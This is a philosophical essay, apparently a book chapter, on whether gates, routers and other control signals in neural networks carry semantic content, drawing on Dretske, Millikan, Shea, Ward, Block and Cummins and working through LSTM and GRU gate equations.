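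I think the better argument for content concerns why the control signal exists. Rupert describes Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which sets off an event, and a structuring cause, which explains why one event leads to another. The arm's position triggers the valve's movement, but Watt connected the arms to the valve because their position depends on engine speed. Likewise, a gate's value triggers the erasure, while its correlation with sentence endings may explain why training connected the gate to the memory in that way. A list of the gate's downstream effects would omit this explanation. But a sceptic can accept the whole explanation and still decline to call the correlation "content".

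### Conditions for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps the information condition and splits use into three conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists when circumstances change slightly.

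Yetman regards these conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. Failing to meet them therefore doesn't establish that a control signal, such as a gate, has no content.

The full-stop gate clearly carries information about sentence endings. To explain exploitability, Yetman compares using a map of Toronto to find one's way with using it to soak up spilled milk. Only the first use depends on the map's information about streets. An experimenter could try to test whether erasing a memory similarly depends on the gate's information about sentence endings by forcing the gate shut in the middle of a sentence. If the network only lost its information about the subject and got the next verb wrong, the gate would seem to do no more than erase. If the network predicted a capital letter and a new subject, it would be behaving as though the sentence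 had ended.

Even the second result would be ambiguous. An erased memory is normally followed by a new sentence, so the erasure alone might produce the prediction. In a GRU, the update gate affects later predictions only through the memory, so an experimenter who left the gate alone and wrote the erased memory in directly would get the same predictions. Similarly, the governor's arms affect the engine only through the valve.

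Under Yetman's conditions, the gate would probably still represent sentence endings, provided that resetting the memory there helps the network handle sentences robustly. The requirement of related behaviour excludes some candidate contents. The Toronto map, for example, carries information about the ink available at the printer's but doesn't represent it, because nothing the map's owner does with it concerns ink. The requirement excludes much less for the gate, because sentence endings, full stops and the start of new sentences nearly always occur together.

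Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman considers this a weakness, since a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. For control signals it may be an advantage, because a state's control role also varies with the inputs. The same gate might represent sentence endings when the task is to make verbs agree with their subjects, and nothing when the task is to count brackets.

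The two accounts differ most over error. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that neither is enough on its own. A driver with a perfect map who holds the compass backwards will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation off the list of conditions. But both examples assume that a map can be accurate or inaccurate, and it is doubtful whether a gate can be either.

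### Closing at "Dr."

When the gate closes at "Dr.", the network loses information it still needs. Unlike a governor with a rusty hinge, the gate is not broken, since it computes exactly what its weights specify. Calling the closure a malfunction therefore makes sense only if the gate has a function that it has failed to perform.

For Ramsey, a gate of this kind is a relay, so its closure does not misrepresent anything. The network has erased its memory at a bad time, much as a motion-sensing light switches off while someone is sitting still. Van Gelder's view of the governor suggests the same. Dretske's strict notion of information also rules out error, because the closure carries the information that a sentence has ended or "Dr." has just occurred, which is true. Under Harding's criteria, the closure can be an error about the world, but only if the property in question is the end of a sentence.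 If the property is the presence of a dot, the gate was right. Yetman's conditions allow the closure to be an error but do not require that error be possible.

We need a reason to prefer "a sentence has ended" to the longer description that includes "Dr." before we can reach a definite verdict. Rupert considers a person who greets a stranger, Tom, with "Hi, John". A theory on which the person's internal state represents "John or Tom" would fit this episode, but Rupert argues that it would overfit and so predict new cases badly. His argument works for an occasional slip, but our gate closes at "Dr." every time, so the longer description predicts its behaviour better.

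Dretske's own solution appeals to learning. If a state sometimes responds to horses as well as cows, but only its responses to cows led to success while the animal was learning, it has acquired the function of indicating cows, and its response to a horse is a mistake. Bechtel's 1998 account also explains misrepresentation by the information for which a state was selected. On this view, the gate's closure at "Dr." is an error about the world if training connected the gate to the memory because closing at real sentence endings improved the network's predictions. In 2011 Bechtel drops the appeal to history and says that a state's role in control makes it a representation. But the account still refers to a system that is functioning correctly, and without history something else has to set the standard for correct functioning.

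Training history may not single out one content either. Closing the gate improves predictions when the old memory is no longer useful, which is often but not always at the end of a sentence. If the next sentence begins with "She", the network may still need the previous subject. The gate's function could therefore be to indicate that a sentence has ended or that the memory is no longer useful. If the gate closed at "Dr." in the first line of a text, with nothing worth keeping in memory, the closure would be an error under the first function but correct under the second.

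All these verdicts assume that the gate's content, if it has any, describes how things are. Yetman explicitly limits the account to such content. If the gate's content is instead an instruction to erase the memory, its closing at "Dr." is not false, and the network has carried out the instruction.

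## Whether a control signal can have the content of an instruction

Reading a closed gate as an instruction still gives it content, because an instruction may or may not be carried out. This reading is the main alternative to the view that control signals mean nothing. It also seems to suit gates and routers better than the claim that they describe the input, since they matter for what they make other states do. But having an effect isn't enough to make something an instruction. Nobody thinks a light switch instructs the lamp, so a theory of instructions has to explain why a gate would be different.

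### Shopping lists and food calls

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that the same list of groceries could serve as a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, a shopper should change the contents of the bag, while someone taking inventory should correct the list. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

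The words on both lists are the same, so the difference must lie in how the lists are used. Millikan explains this difference through functions. A thing's function is roughly the effect that has kept things of its kind in existence. A directive representation has the function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about a certain condition. A descriptive representation helps its user succeed only if a certain condition already holds. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps someone stay dry only if there is one there. A state can have a function that it seldom performs. Most desires probably never come true, and an eye may blink uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out.

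Some representations both describe a situation and direct behavior. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, its call brings the chicks over to eat, which only benefits them if there is food there. The call therefore has the descriptive content "here's food now" and the directive content "come here now and eat". The chicks respond to it without combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones, because an animal that represents facts and goals separately must also be able to combine them by inference before it can use them.

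Millikan's examples are animals and people, but the gate that closes at full stops fits her account well. It responds to sentence endings and erases the memory without the network first combining a fact with a goal. If training can give a state a function, the closed gate might mean both that a sentence has ended and that the memory should be erased. If the gate closed at the full stop in "Dr.", only the claim that a sentence has ended would be false.

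### Artiga's objection

This account may assign directive content too easily. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that on Millikan's theory every representation has to be a pushmi-pullyu. On that theory, a representation always stands between a mechanism that produces it and another that uses it. The using mechanism can succeed only if some condition holds, which gives the representation descriptive content. The representation also has the function of making that mechanism produce some effect, and if that is enough for directive content, every representation has both kinds. Ordinary beliefs would then also be instructions, and orders would also be descriptions. The theory also couldn't explain how purely directive representations arise, and Artiga takes that explanation to be the main reason for accepting pushmi-pullyus. A simpler theory would give pushmi-pullyus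 only descriptive content, so a gate might have descriptive content but not the content of an instruction.

Artiga argues that a state can be directive without being tied to a particular response. Beavers, for example, slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and other beavers might respond by hiding, fleeing, attacking or guarding the burrow. To establish that the slap means danger under Millikan's theory, we have to identify what made all these responses useful. This requires a definite set of responses, and the slap has the function of producing some member of that set.

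Millikan has since replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the theory and omits features that block the conclusion. Other defenders of pushmi-pullyus are willing to give up the theory. They argue that, whatever the right theory of content is, the notion helps explain how simple organisms adapt to their surroundings without inference. But they doubt that it explains much about human thought and language, and they regard a state that operates without inference as a borderline representation at best, which would make a gate a borderline case too.

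Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) avoids the conclusion by tying content to explanation. "Hide or flee or attack or guard the burrow" is too mixed a condition to explain why any one response occurs or why it has lasted, so it isn't the slap's directive content. For Shea, a system's task functions are roughly the outcomes that it produces robustly and that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. A state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C directly helps to explain how the system achieves those outcomes. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining directly helps to explain this, and the explanation doesn't depend on the state having produced C.

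A motor command to raise an arm shows how a state can meet both definitions. The command produces the movement, so it is directive. The body also uses the command as a sign that the arm is about to rise, and tenses muscles in the legs and pelvis before it does. This use gives the command descriptive content.

Shea also discusses a state that is in effect a control signal. In a task where the right choice depends sometimes on the colour of a display and sometimes on its motion, one state in the prefrontal cortex carries information about both colour and motion, while another carries the context and determines which of them drives the choice. Shea gives the context state the purely descriptive content that colour will be the basis of reward, though it could also be read as the instruction "use colour". He reserves directive content for the later state that drives a movement to the left or right.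 If Shea is right, selecting what another state does isn't enough to make a state an instruction. The context state would also be a counterexample to the thesis that control signals have no content.

### Ward on triggers

These accounts mostly concern which content a representation has. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation at all, which extends Ramsey's challenge from descriptions to instructions. Ward uses "directive state" for any state that shapes what a system does, whether or not it has content. A trigger is a directive state that reliably brings about one behaviour without representing a command. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but the heart doesn't command the blood to distribute it. Likewise, the firing of a spinal motor neuron makes a muscle more likely to contract,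 but it doesn't represent the command "contract".

Ward sets two constraints on an answer. The Pre-Theoretic Constraint requires it to fit things people ordinarily regard as directions, such as blueprints, furniture assembly instructions and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner. The Goldilocks Constraint requires it to be neither so loose that it counts triggers as representations nor so strict that it excludes states to which scientists usefully ascribe content. Existing answers to Ramsey don't help much, because they concern descriptions. One common answer requires that a representation of a bagel be able to occur when there is no bagel around. This requirement only makes sense for states whose function is to track bagels, and an intention to buy one has a different function.

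The closest existing account is Carolyn Price's, which Ward reads in two main ways. On one reading, a state has directive content if it prompts behaviour that serves different functions on different occasions. Someone may raise an arm to greet a friend or to block the sun, so explaining why the movement was appropriate requires mentioning the person's goal. The heart always moves blood for the same purpose, so its movement needs no such explanation. Ward objects that this reading ignores what happens inside the system. A bacterium's flagellum sometimes moves it towards food and sometimes away from danger, but this doesn't show that the bacterium represents goals, because the mechanism inside it could be very simple.

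The other reading adds that different states must prompt the behaviour on those occasions. For example, two bee dances for different locations might cause the same flight movement in different winds. Ward doubts that whether one state is a representation should depend on whether other states can cause the same behaviour. Price's account also implies that an animal whose navigation system always takes it back to its birthplace can't represent that destination, because the function of its movements never varies. Ward thinks it could, if a single state made the animal swim home through water and fly home through air.

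Ward's own proposal, based on cases like this, is that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. For instance, a state of the premotor cortex that represents grasping can make a monkey use different fingers for different objects. Ascribing content to the state helps explain why the outcome stays the same while the behaviour changes. If a state always prompted the same behaviour, an ordinary causal explanation would be enough.

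A contribution is specific, roughly, if fine-grained changes to the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. This rules out states of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced during a throw, since they contribute equally to many other actions. The behaviours only have to be possible, so a state that has always caused grasping in the same way still counts if it would have caused grasping with other fingers after an injury.

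On this test, the arms of Watt's governor don't represent an instruction to open the steam valve, because they can open it only by moving the linkage. Ward therefore agrees with van Gelder that the governor is not representational.

### Whether instructions require flexibility

Many philosophers would draw the opposite conclusion from Ward's test. In a tradition that goes back to David Lewis, a signal is an instruction if its receiver always responds in the same way. Someone who hears "the British are coming" must still decide what to do, while someone who hears "attack by sea" does not. On this view, the more rigidly a gate worked, the better an instruction it would be. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind of content it has. Rigid coupling can't be what makes it a representation, because then the heart would count as instructing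 the blood.

The test also denies content to many motor commands that neuroscientists describe as representations, because it allows only states with several routes to an outcome to be directive. Commands that drive particular movements fail this condition, yet they are an important part of how scientists explain behaviour. Shea makes this criticism of Price, interpreting Price's view in a way that brings it close to Ward's. Ward accepts that the test is revisionary but argues that scientists already use "represent" too freely. Denying content seems a serious drawback for motor commands, but less so for gates, which researchers have less reason to treat as representations.

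In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson argues that even a reflex can depend on representation. Some predators are born with an aversion to bright colours, which often indicate poisonous prey. If harmless mimics replaced all the poisonous animals, the predator would still turn away from bright colours. Its visual state would have the same causal role, but it would no longer carry information about poison, and avoiding the prey would no longer benefit the predator. Ganson concludes that the information helped explain why avoiding the prey had been beneficial before. Ramsey had compared such states to the firing pin of a gun, but the pin only has to pass on the effect of the trigger, not carry information about the gun's surroundings.

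Ganson rejects the requirement that sensory states be independent of particular stimuli. Ward requires directive states to be independent of particular behaviours, so the two views are compatible. Suppose we ran the network with the full-stop gate on text full of abbreviations. The gate would still close at every dot, but the network's predictions would get worse. By Ganson's reasoning, that would be evidence that the gate's information about sentence endings had helped the network before. The gate could then represent sentence endings even if it was only a trigger, without the content of an instruction.

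The most serious problem for Ward is how finely to divide behaviours. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these are different behaviours, the heart has several ways of circulating nutrients and no longer looks like a trigger. Ward offers two replies. One is that the explanatory context determines which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation depends on the context too. The other is that two behaviours are distinct only if the system that uses the state treats them as distinct. Ward admits that this reply needs more detail and may be circular.

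### Four components under Ward's test

Ward applies the test to brains, bodies and a steam engine. Applying it to artificial networks is a new step, and the verdicts below aren't Ward's.

A forget-gate unit in an LSTM scales one number in the memory before the network adds anything new. Its contribution is specific, since a small change in the gate's value slightly changes how much of the number is kept. But the unit is a trigger because it can affect the memory only by multiplication.

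The verdict changes if we describe the behaviour as adding or subtracting. A gate value of 0 then empties the memory through two opposite behaviours, lowering a stored 5 by 5 and raising a stored −3 by 3. This looks like the heartbeat problem again, and Ward's second reply works well here, because the memory cell performs the same multiplication both times. Another reason to resist calling the gate's value an instruction is that the network can't fail to carry it out in normal operation, since any number times zero is zero.

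Suppose a router chooses expert 7. If the outcome is just that expert 7 runs, the router has only one way to bring it about, so its choice is a trigger. But if expert 7 closes whatever bracket is open, favouring a round bracket in one text and a square one in another, then choosing it leads to one outcome, a closed bracket, through different outputs. It doesn't matter that the expert makes the adjustment rather than the router, because the adjustments in Ward's grasping example also happen downstream of the premotor state.

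Specificity is the harder condition to meet. If every expert served a recognisable outcome, changing the router's choice would change the outcome in a fairly specific way. But attempts to find one clear subject for each expert have mostly failed, so many experts may, like the cerebellum, contribute to many kinds of outcome. A router's choice could therefore have directive content for some experts and not for others.

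Suppose a component in a language model becomes active when a user asks for help with something harmful, and later components then produce a refusal. The refusal may be a short apology, an explanation in French or an offer of safer help. The user doesn't get the harmful help in any of these cases, so the component seems able to bring about the same outcome in several ways. A researcher could test this by blocking the model's usual opening words and checking whether the component still leads to a refusal in other words, much as a person with an injured hand may still manage to grasp an object.

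The component would also need to make a specific contribution, so one that only made the model more cautious about everything would fail the test. If changing the component's state changed which kinds of help the model withheld, there would be good reason to say that it represents an instruction to refuse. Unlike the forget gate's "instruction", this one might not be carried out, because later components could still cause the model to help. Researchers would have to measure real refusal circuits to find out whether they work like this.

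The same component may be a trigger when described at a lower level. If it adds the same vector to the residual stream every time, adding that vector is its only behaviour at that level. Ward's test concerns the behaviour of the system that contains the state, which favours looking at the text the model produces. But a researcher who treats a single layer as the system will look at the vector and reach the opposite conclusion.

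Suppose a layer divides 100 steps of computation among three modules, giving them 60, 30 and 10 steps on one input and 20, 40 and 40 on another. Each share is a trigger that determines how long one module runs. If the layer also receives a number that sets the total, such as 100 or 80, that number makes a specific contribution to the total and can do so through many different divisions of the steps. It therefore passes Ward's test as an instruction about how much computation to use. If training had instead fixed the total in the weights, no hidden state would carry the instruction.

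Here too, a coarser description reverses the conclusion. If running 100 steps counts as a single behaviour however the layer divides them, the number that sets the total is only a trigger. On the finer description, the test may also be too permissive, because the setting of a thermostat that can both heat and cool a room would pass for similar reasons.

Ward offers two replies to the problem of grain. The appeal to whatever uses the state is more promising for networks, because researchers can examine the later components. A memory cell handles a stored 5 and a stored −3 in the same way, but the components that write a refusal may well perform different computations for an apology and an offer of safer help. If so, the forget gate would be a trigger, while there would be reason to say the refusal component has content, and this distinction would not depend on the researcher's interests.

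Ward's conditions concern only what a state causes or could cause. If the refusal component has directive content, the claim that control signals have no semantic content is false, but the component's downstream effects might still determine what it means. Those effects would have to include what the component would do if its usual route were blocked, which a record of its normal operation might never show.

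## The argument that control states mean only what they cause

The claim that a control signal means nothing beyond its effects depends on several others, which different philosophers have defended separately. Put together, they make this argument:

1. A state has content only if the conditions under which it would be correct or fulfilled help to explain what the system does.
2. A control signal contributes only the selection, scaling or timing of an operation on other states.
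3. A causal explanation of that contribution doesn't need to mention any such conditions. So control signals have no semantic content.
4. The labels that researchers give control signals by decoding them therefore describe only what causes the signals or correlates with them. So researchers should instead specify what each signal does when they intervene on it.

### Content and explanation

Premise 1 keeps us from attributing content too easily. Without some such requirement, a door stop might represent the instruction "stop moving here", an example Ward takes from Ramsey. Ward also cites van Gelder's test, under which whether a system contains representations depends on whether describing it in those terms explains anything we couldn't explain before. Sceptics about representation and many of their opponents accept this standard.

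Functional-role theories give content a different basis. Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) defends a version in which part of a symbol's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how it functions in the reasoning and decisions that link sensory input to behaviour. For example, the arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" means "if … then" because adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", while adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to prevent "Felix is a cat". The arrow gets its meaning from its effect on the sentences around it, without standing for any object. Block doesn't discuss gates, but a gate does something similar when it determines whether a payload reaches the next step. If conceptual role is enough for meaning, then "it means only what it causes" is a theory of the gate's content rather than a reason to deny that it has any.

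Conceptual role semantics doesn't quite support the claim that control states mean only what they cause. A state's conceptual role includes its causes as well as its effects, and it leaves out many effects. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, gives the example of happy thoughts that strengthen the immune system, an effect that has nothing to do with what the thoughts mean. Similarly, two people don't necessarily mean different things because one of them reasons more slowly. A gate that determines which facts reach a prediction may therefore have a conceptual role, while a signal that only sets how long a module runs may have none.

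In Block's theory, conceptual role is also only half of meaning, and the other half is the relation between a symbol and what it refers to. Block uses Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet where a different liquid takes the place of water. Someone on Earth and a physical duplicate on Twin Earth would both jump into a pool to put out their burning trousers for the same internal reasons, but their thoughts would be about different liquids. Two identical networks could differ in the same way if one processed English and the other processed a musical notation in which the same dot ended a phrase. Their gates would have the same internal role, but only the gate in the English network could represent sentences correctly or incorrectly.

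A defender of premise 1 can reply that a role without any relation to the world isn't yet content, because it can't be correct or incorrect. Block considers it a verbal question whether this half of meaning should be called content. The objection therefore affects the wording of the conclusion more than whether the argument works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take a middle position. They think a state's content often depends on its causal role, including what causes it, but they don't commit to the view that the role is all there is to content.

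### Selecting and informing at once

Premise 2 is most convincing for signals that act the same way on all content, such as a recurrent gate that keeps the same share of the memory whatever the memory holds. Such a signal seems to contribute nothing beyond its effect on something else.

But a state can carry information just by selecting something. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory records this. Cummins calls such information control-implicit and notes that programmers rely on it constantly.

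Control-implicit information can also be false. Cummins imagines a chess program that considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game, so it turns to the queen too soon. Turning to the queen amounts to assuming that no other move is good enough, but the program doesn't represent this assumption anywhere. Cummins doesn't count the assumption as one of the program's beliefs, so a defender of premise 2 could accept the example and insist that inexplicit information isn't content.

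A circuit from Geiger and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It takes a pair of shapes and a pair of faces as input. One internal variable, $B_1$, is 1 if the shapes match, and another, $B_2$, is 1 if the faces have the same expression. The circuit outputs 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues conclude that $B_2$ represents whether the expressions are the same. They don't call it a control signal, but it works as one, because the circuit outputs $B_1$ when $B_2$ is 1 and the opposite of $B_1$ when $B_2$ is 0.

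Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling. The output should be 1, but if an experimenter forces $B_2$ to 0, the circuit outputs 0. If we explain this only by saying that $B_2$ reversed the result about the shapes, we leave out the reason the reversal was a mistake, which is that the faces matched.

The circuit is symmetric, so we could equally say that $B_1$ controls $B_2$. But if the faces match on nearly every input, the output usually follows the shapes, and $B_2$ is clearly the control signal. It would be odd if $B_2$ lost its content just because the inputs had become less varied. Premise 2 therefore seems true of the control role but false of some states that have that role. If so, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a state doesn't get content from controlling something. The state may still have content for another reason.

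### What a causal explanation leaves out

Cummins provides some of the best support for premise 3. He argues that a chess program can execute the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" without representing it, just as a rubber band doesn't represent the rule "if pulled, then stretch". To know the rule, the program would have to be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and test it against evidence. A gate's weights make it close under certain conditions, but an ordinary network can't reason about those weights or revise them while it runs. This fits Ward's view that triggers need only a simple causal explanation. Even Shea, who defends representation, leaves room for such explanations. He accepts, in a reply to critics, that the effects of brain lesions or priming depend on properties of the states that carry content, not on the content itself.

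However, Cummins's argument is about rules. The same chess program does represent the positions of the pieces, and a gate's current value might be more like a recorded position than like the rule that produced it.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous. A complete causal explanation of any hidden state's effects, including a payload's, can leave out correctness and fulfilment. For example, we could explain why a pocket calculator displays 12 after someone enters 7 + 5 by describing only currents and switches. But the fact that its internal states stand for numbers still helps explain why its answers are right and why a calculator with different circuits gives the same ones. For the argument to apply specifically to control signals, premise 3 has to mean that mentioning correctness or fulfilment would add nothing to the causal explanation.

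On that reading, the premise is false if some control signals are flexible enough to count as instructions. A component that led to refusals in several different ways might be one. Geiger and colleagues describe another way content could add something. A child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces may have learned to compare relations in general. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. We couldn't predict this from a record of what the child's internal states did with faces, but we could if we knew that one of them represents sameness. Similarly, if a gate represents sentence endings, it should close at question marks even if researchers have tested it only on full stops. A sceptic could reply that we can predict this just by knowing what makes the gate close, without calling anything its content. But then the causes of a control signal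 matter to its interpretation as much as its effects.

### What decoded labels describe

Neuroscience offers a good precedent for premise 4. People see spots of light when they press on their closed eyes, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. A probe could presumably decode pressure from these neurons. Yet Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists describe them as representing only light, because only their response to light has to do with vision. So even when a probe predicts a label accurately, the label may name something that causes a state without being part of its content.

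Researchers still need labels that describe what a control state responds to. "Closing this gate erases the memory" describes what happens once the gate closes, but not when it will close, and predicting what the network will do with a new text requires both. An informative interchange intervention on a gate also requires one input that opens it and another that closes it, which researchers can find most quickly if they know what the gate responds to.

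A list of effects is also incomplete without the setting in which they occur. Cummins gives the example of directions to a house that mention only left turns, right turns and numbers of intersections. They lead to a particular place, but nobody could tell which one without following them or consulting a map. Similarly, opening a gate may cause a network to name a city on one input and close a bracket on another, depending on the payload. Anyone specifying the gate's effects has to say which payloads are involved, and may have to decode them to do so.

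### A layer that allocates computation

The argument looks strongest for a layer that learns how much computation to give each token. In one design, the mixture of depths, a router determines which tokens a transformer block processes and which skip it. As *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) explains, the router computes one number, $r_i$, from each token's vector $x_i$. Only a fixed number of tokens, $C$, can go through the block, so the layer picks those with the highest values of $r_i$. It then multiplies the block's output $f(x_i)$ by $r_i$, which allows training to adjust the router:

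$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f(x_i) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } C \text{ highest}\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a sequence has four tokens and $C$ is 2. If the router's values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the token with 0.6 goes through the block. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the token with 0.6 skips it, even though its vector may be the same in both cases. So the layer's choice could at most mean that the token needs the block more than most of the others do, not simply that the token is difficult.

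Such choices are nevertheless usually described in terms of difficulty. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) trained models of 5–6 million parameters and found that they skipped the most computation when copying a sequence and less when sorting one, which requires comparisons. In a passage of Shakespeare, the later routers reduced processing more for punctuation, spaces and predictable characters than for characters in the middle of words. The paper concludes that the router had learned a signal sensitive to difficulty. But the Shakespeare result comes from a sample passage, and the paper leaves measurements against frequency and entropy to future work. A router that responded mainly to punctuation and spaces might have produced much the same pattern.

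*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured how a gate's value relates to token difficulty in a model that processes each token repeatedly and uses the gate to control how much each step writes. The correlation between the gate's value and the token's loss was only between −0.07 and −0.04. A lower value means a more open gate, so the gate tended to open slightly more for harder tokens, but even a correlation of −0.07 accounts for just 0.5% of the variation. The paper also sorted tokens into ten groups by their loss before the repeated steps began. Over six steps, the loss fell by 5.02 nats in the hardest group and 0.49 in the easiest, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by roughly 150 and 1.6 respectively. This difference doesn't show that the gate directs computation to hard tokens. They probably improved more mainly because they had more room to improve, since a token's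 loss can't fall below zero.

Other results are also hard to label. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes its models' allocation of computation as interpretable. But it found no correlation between how two trained models reused their modules, and it takes this as a sign that the choice of what to skip is arbitrary. This is weak evidence, because only one of the models could skip modules. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) concludes that allocation reflects meaningful signals in tasks where each token's complexity is explicit, but that its interpretation becomes ambiguous in natural language.

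Researchers may be unable to find the concept because its code is distributed, though a defender of the thesis could say they can't find it because it doesn't exist. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers couldn't find variables like $B_1$ and $B_2$ in any set of individual units. They found them after rotating the activation space, which means measuring along new directions that combine many units. Codes are even harder to find in certain small recurrent networks, which store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its order of magnitude for the symbol's position. No linear method can separate the two.

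A linear probe can fail to decode information carried by just two gates. Suppose each gate is either 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a token is inside a quotation exactly when the two gates differ. Neither gate alone carries any information about whether the token is in a quotation. A linear probe on both gates classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe that checks whether the gates differ is always right.

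Decoding can also fail because the probe is trained to predict the wrong quantity. High loss is a poor guide to whether more computation would help. The next digit of a random phone number, for example, is very hard to predict, and more computation won't improve the prediction. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* found that some noisy documents needed less computation, which doesn't fit the idea that the hardest text gets the most. The allocation might instead follow the expected benefit of another step. To test this, researchers could force an extra step for each token, record how much the loss fell, and train a probe to predict that drop from the allocation layer's state. Because the label would come from an intervention, the probe would be decoding the expected effect of the extra step.

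Researchers could also test whether the allocation depends on a useful property of the tokens without having a word for that property. They could shuffle the allocation among the tokens while keeping the total computation the same. If the average loss didn't change, it wouldn't matter which tokens got the computation, and there would be little reason to look for a concept behind the choice. If the loss rose, the original allocation would depend on something useful about the tokens, though it would still be unclear whether the allocation represented that property or merely responded to it.

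### Three versions of the thesis

The strong version holds that no control signal has semantic content in its control role. One clear counterexample would refute it, but these are hard to find because sceptics can redescribe errors. Geiger and colleagues note that if a network mistakes a pair of different faces for a matching pair, a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake will describe the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the response is not an error. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more if the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. For the gate that closes at full stops, a later component might make such a correction by restoring the lost subject after "Dr." but not after a real sentence ending. Finding a correction like this would count heavily against the strong version. Repeated failures to find one in well-understood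 networks would support it, but only as a generalisation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that neuroscientists can't yet rule out many candidate representations in advance, because nobody knows what form successful explanations of cognition will take. The same caution seems right for neural networks.

The moderate version allows control signals to have directive content but not descriptive content. It would lose most of its appeal if the flexible cases existed only in thought experiments and every real control signal worked in just one way. It would be false if another component used a control signal as information about the input. Researchers could test for such use by holding the controlled operation fixed and changing only the copy of the signal that other components receive. No other component can use the signal this way in a plain GRU, because the update gate acts only through the memory.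 In a transformer, later components can read whatever a router reads from the residual stream, and there is some evidence that experts use the directions that routers respond to.

On the methodological version, researchers should intervene on control signals before trying to decode them, whatever the signals turn out to mean. Someone who thinks that gates carry a lot of content can accept this. Geiger and colleagues cite supporting evidence from language models. Locating the variables that cause a model's answers helped predict how the model would handle new variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, in cases where other methods could fail.

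The argument would be weaker if researchers who decoded first could predict behaviour on new inputs just as well with less work. It would also be weaker if intervention results often failed to hold beyond the inputs used to obtain them. Geiger and colleagues warn that this risk grows as the search methods become more powerful, and with no limit on how researchers match a network's states to an algorithm's variables, they can make almost any algorithm fit.

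## Gates in LSTMs, GRUs and selective state-space models

The thesis that describing a control signal's effects is enough to interpret it is most likely to hold for recurrent networks. The equations of an LSTM or a GRU fix what each gate does to the memory before training begins, and training can change only when the gate does it and how strongly.

### The equations of LSTMs and GRUs

An LSTM carries two vectors from one step to the next. The cell state $c_t$ is its long-term memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is the part of that memory that other components can read. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write the update as

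$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)\\
y_t &= U_h h_{t-1} + W_h x_t + b_h\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(y_t)\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, the $U$, $W$ and $b$ terms are weights, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each stored number the cell keeps. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate, $\tanh(y_t)$, goes into the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

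Suppose one entry of the cell holds 3 and the candidate is −0.8, with forget gate $f = 0.9$, input gate $i = 0.5$ and output gate $o = 0.2$. The cell changes to 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3, and the hidden state is 0.2 × tanh(2.3), or about 0.196. If the output gate were closed, the hidden state would be 0, but the cell would still hold 2.3 for later steps.

A GRU uses one vector for both purposes and has two gates:

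$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(U_z h_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z)\\
r_t &= \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)\\
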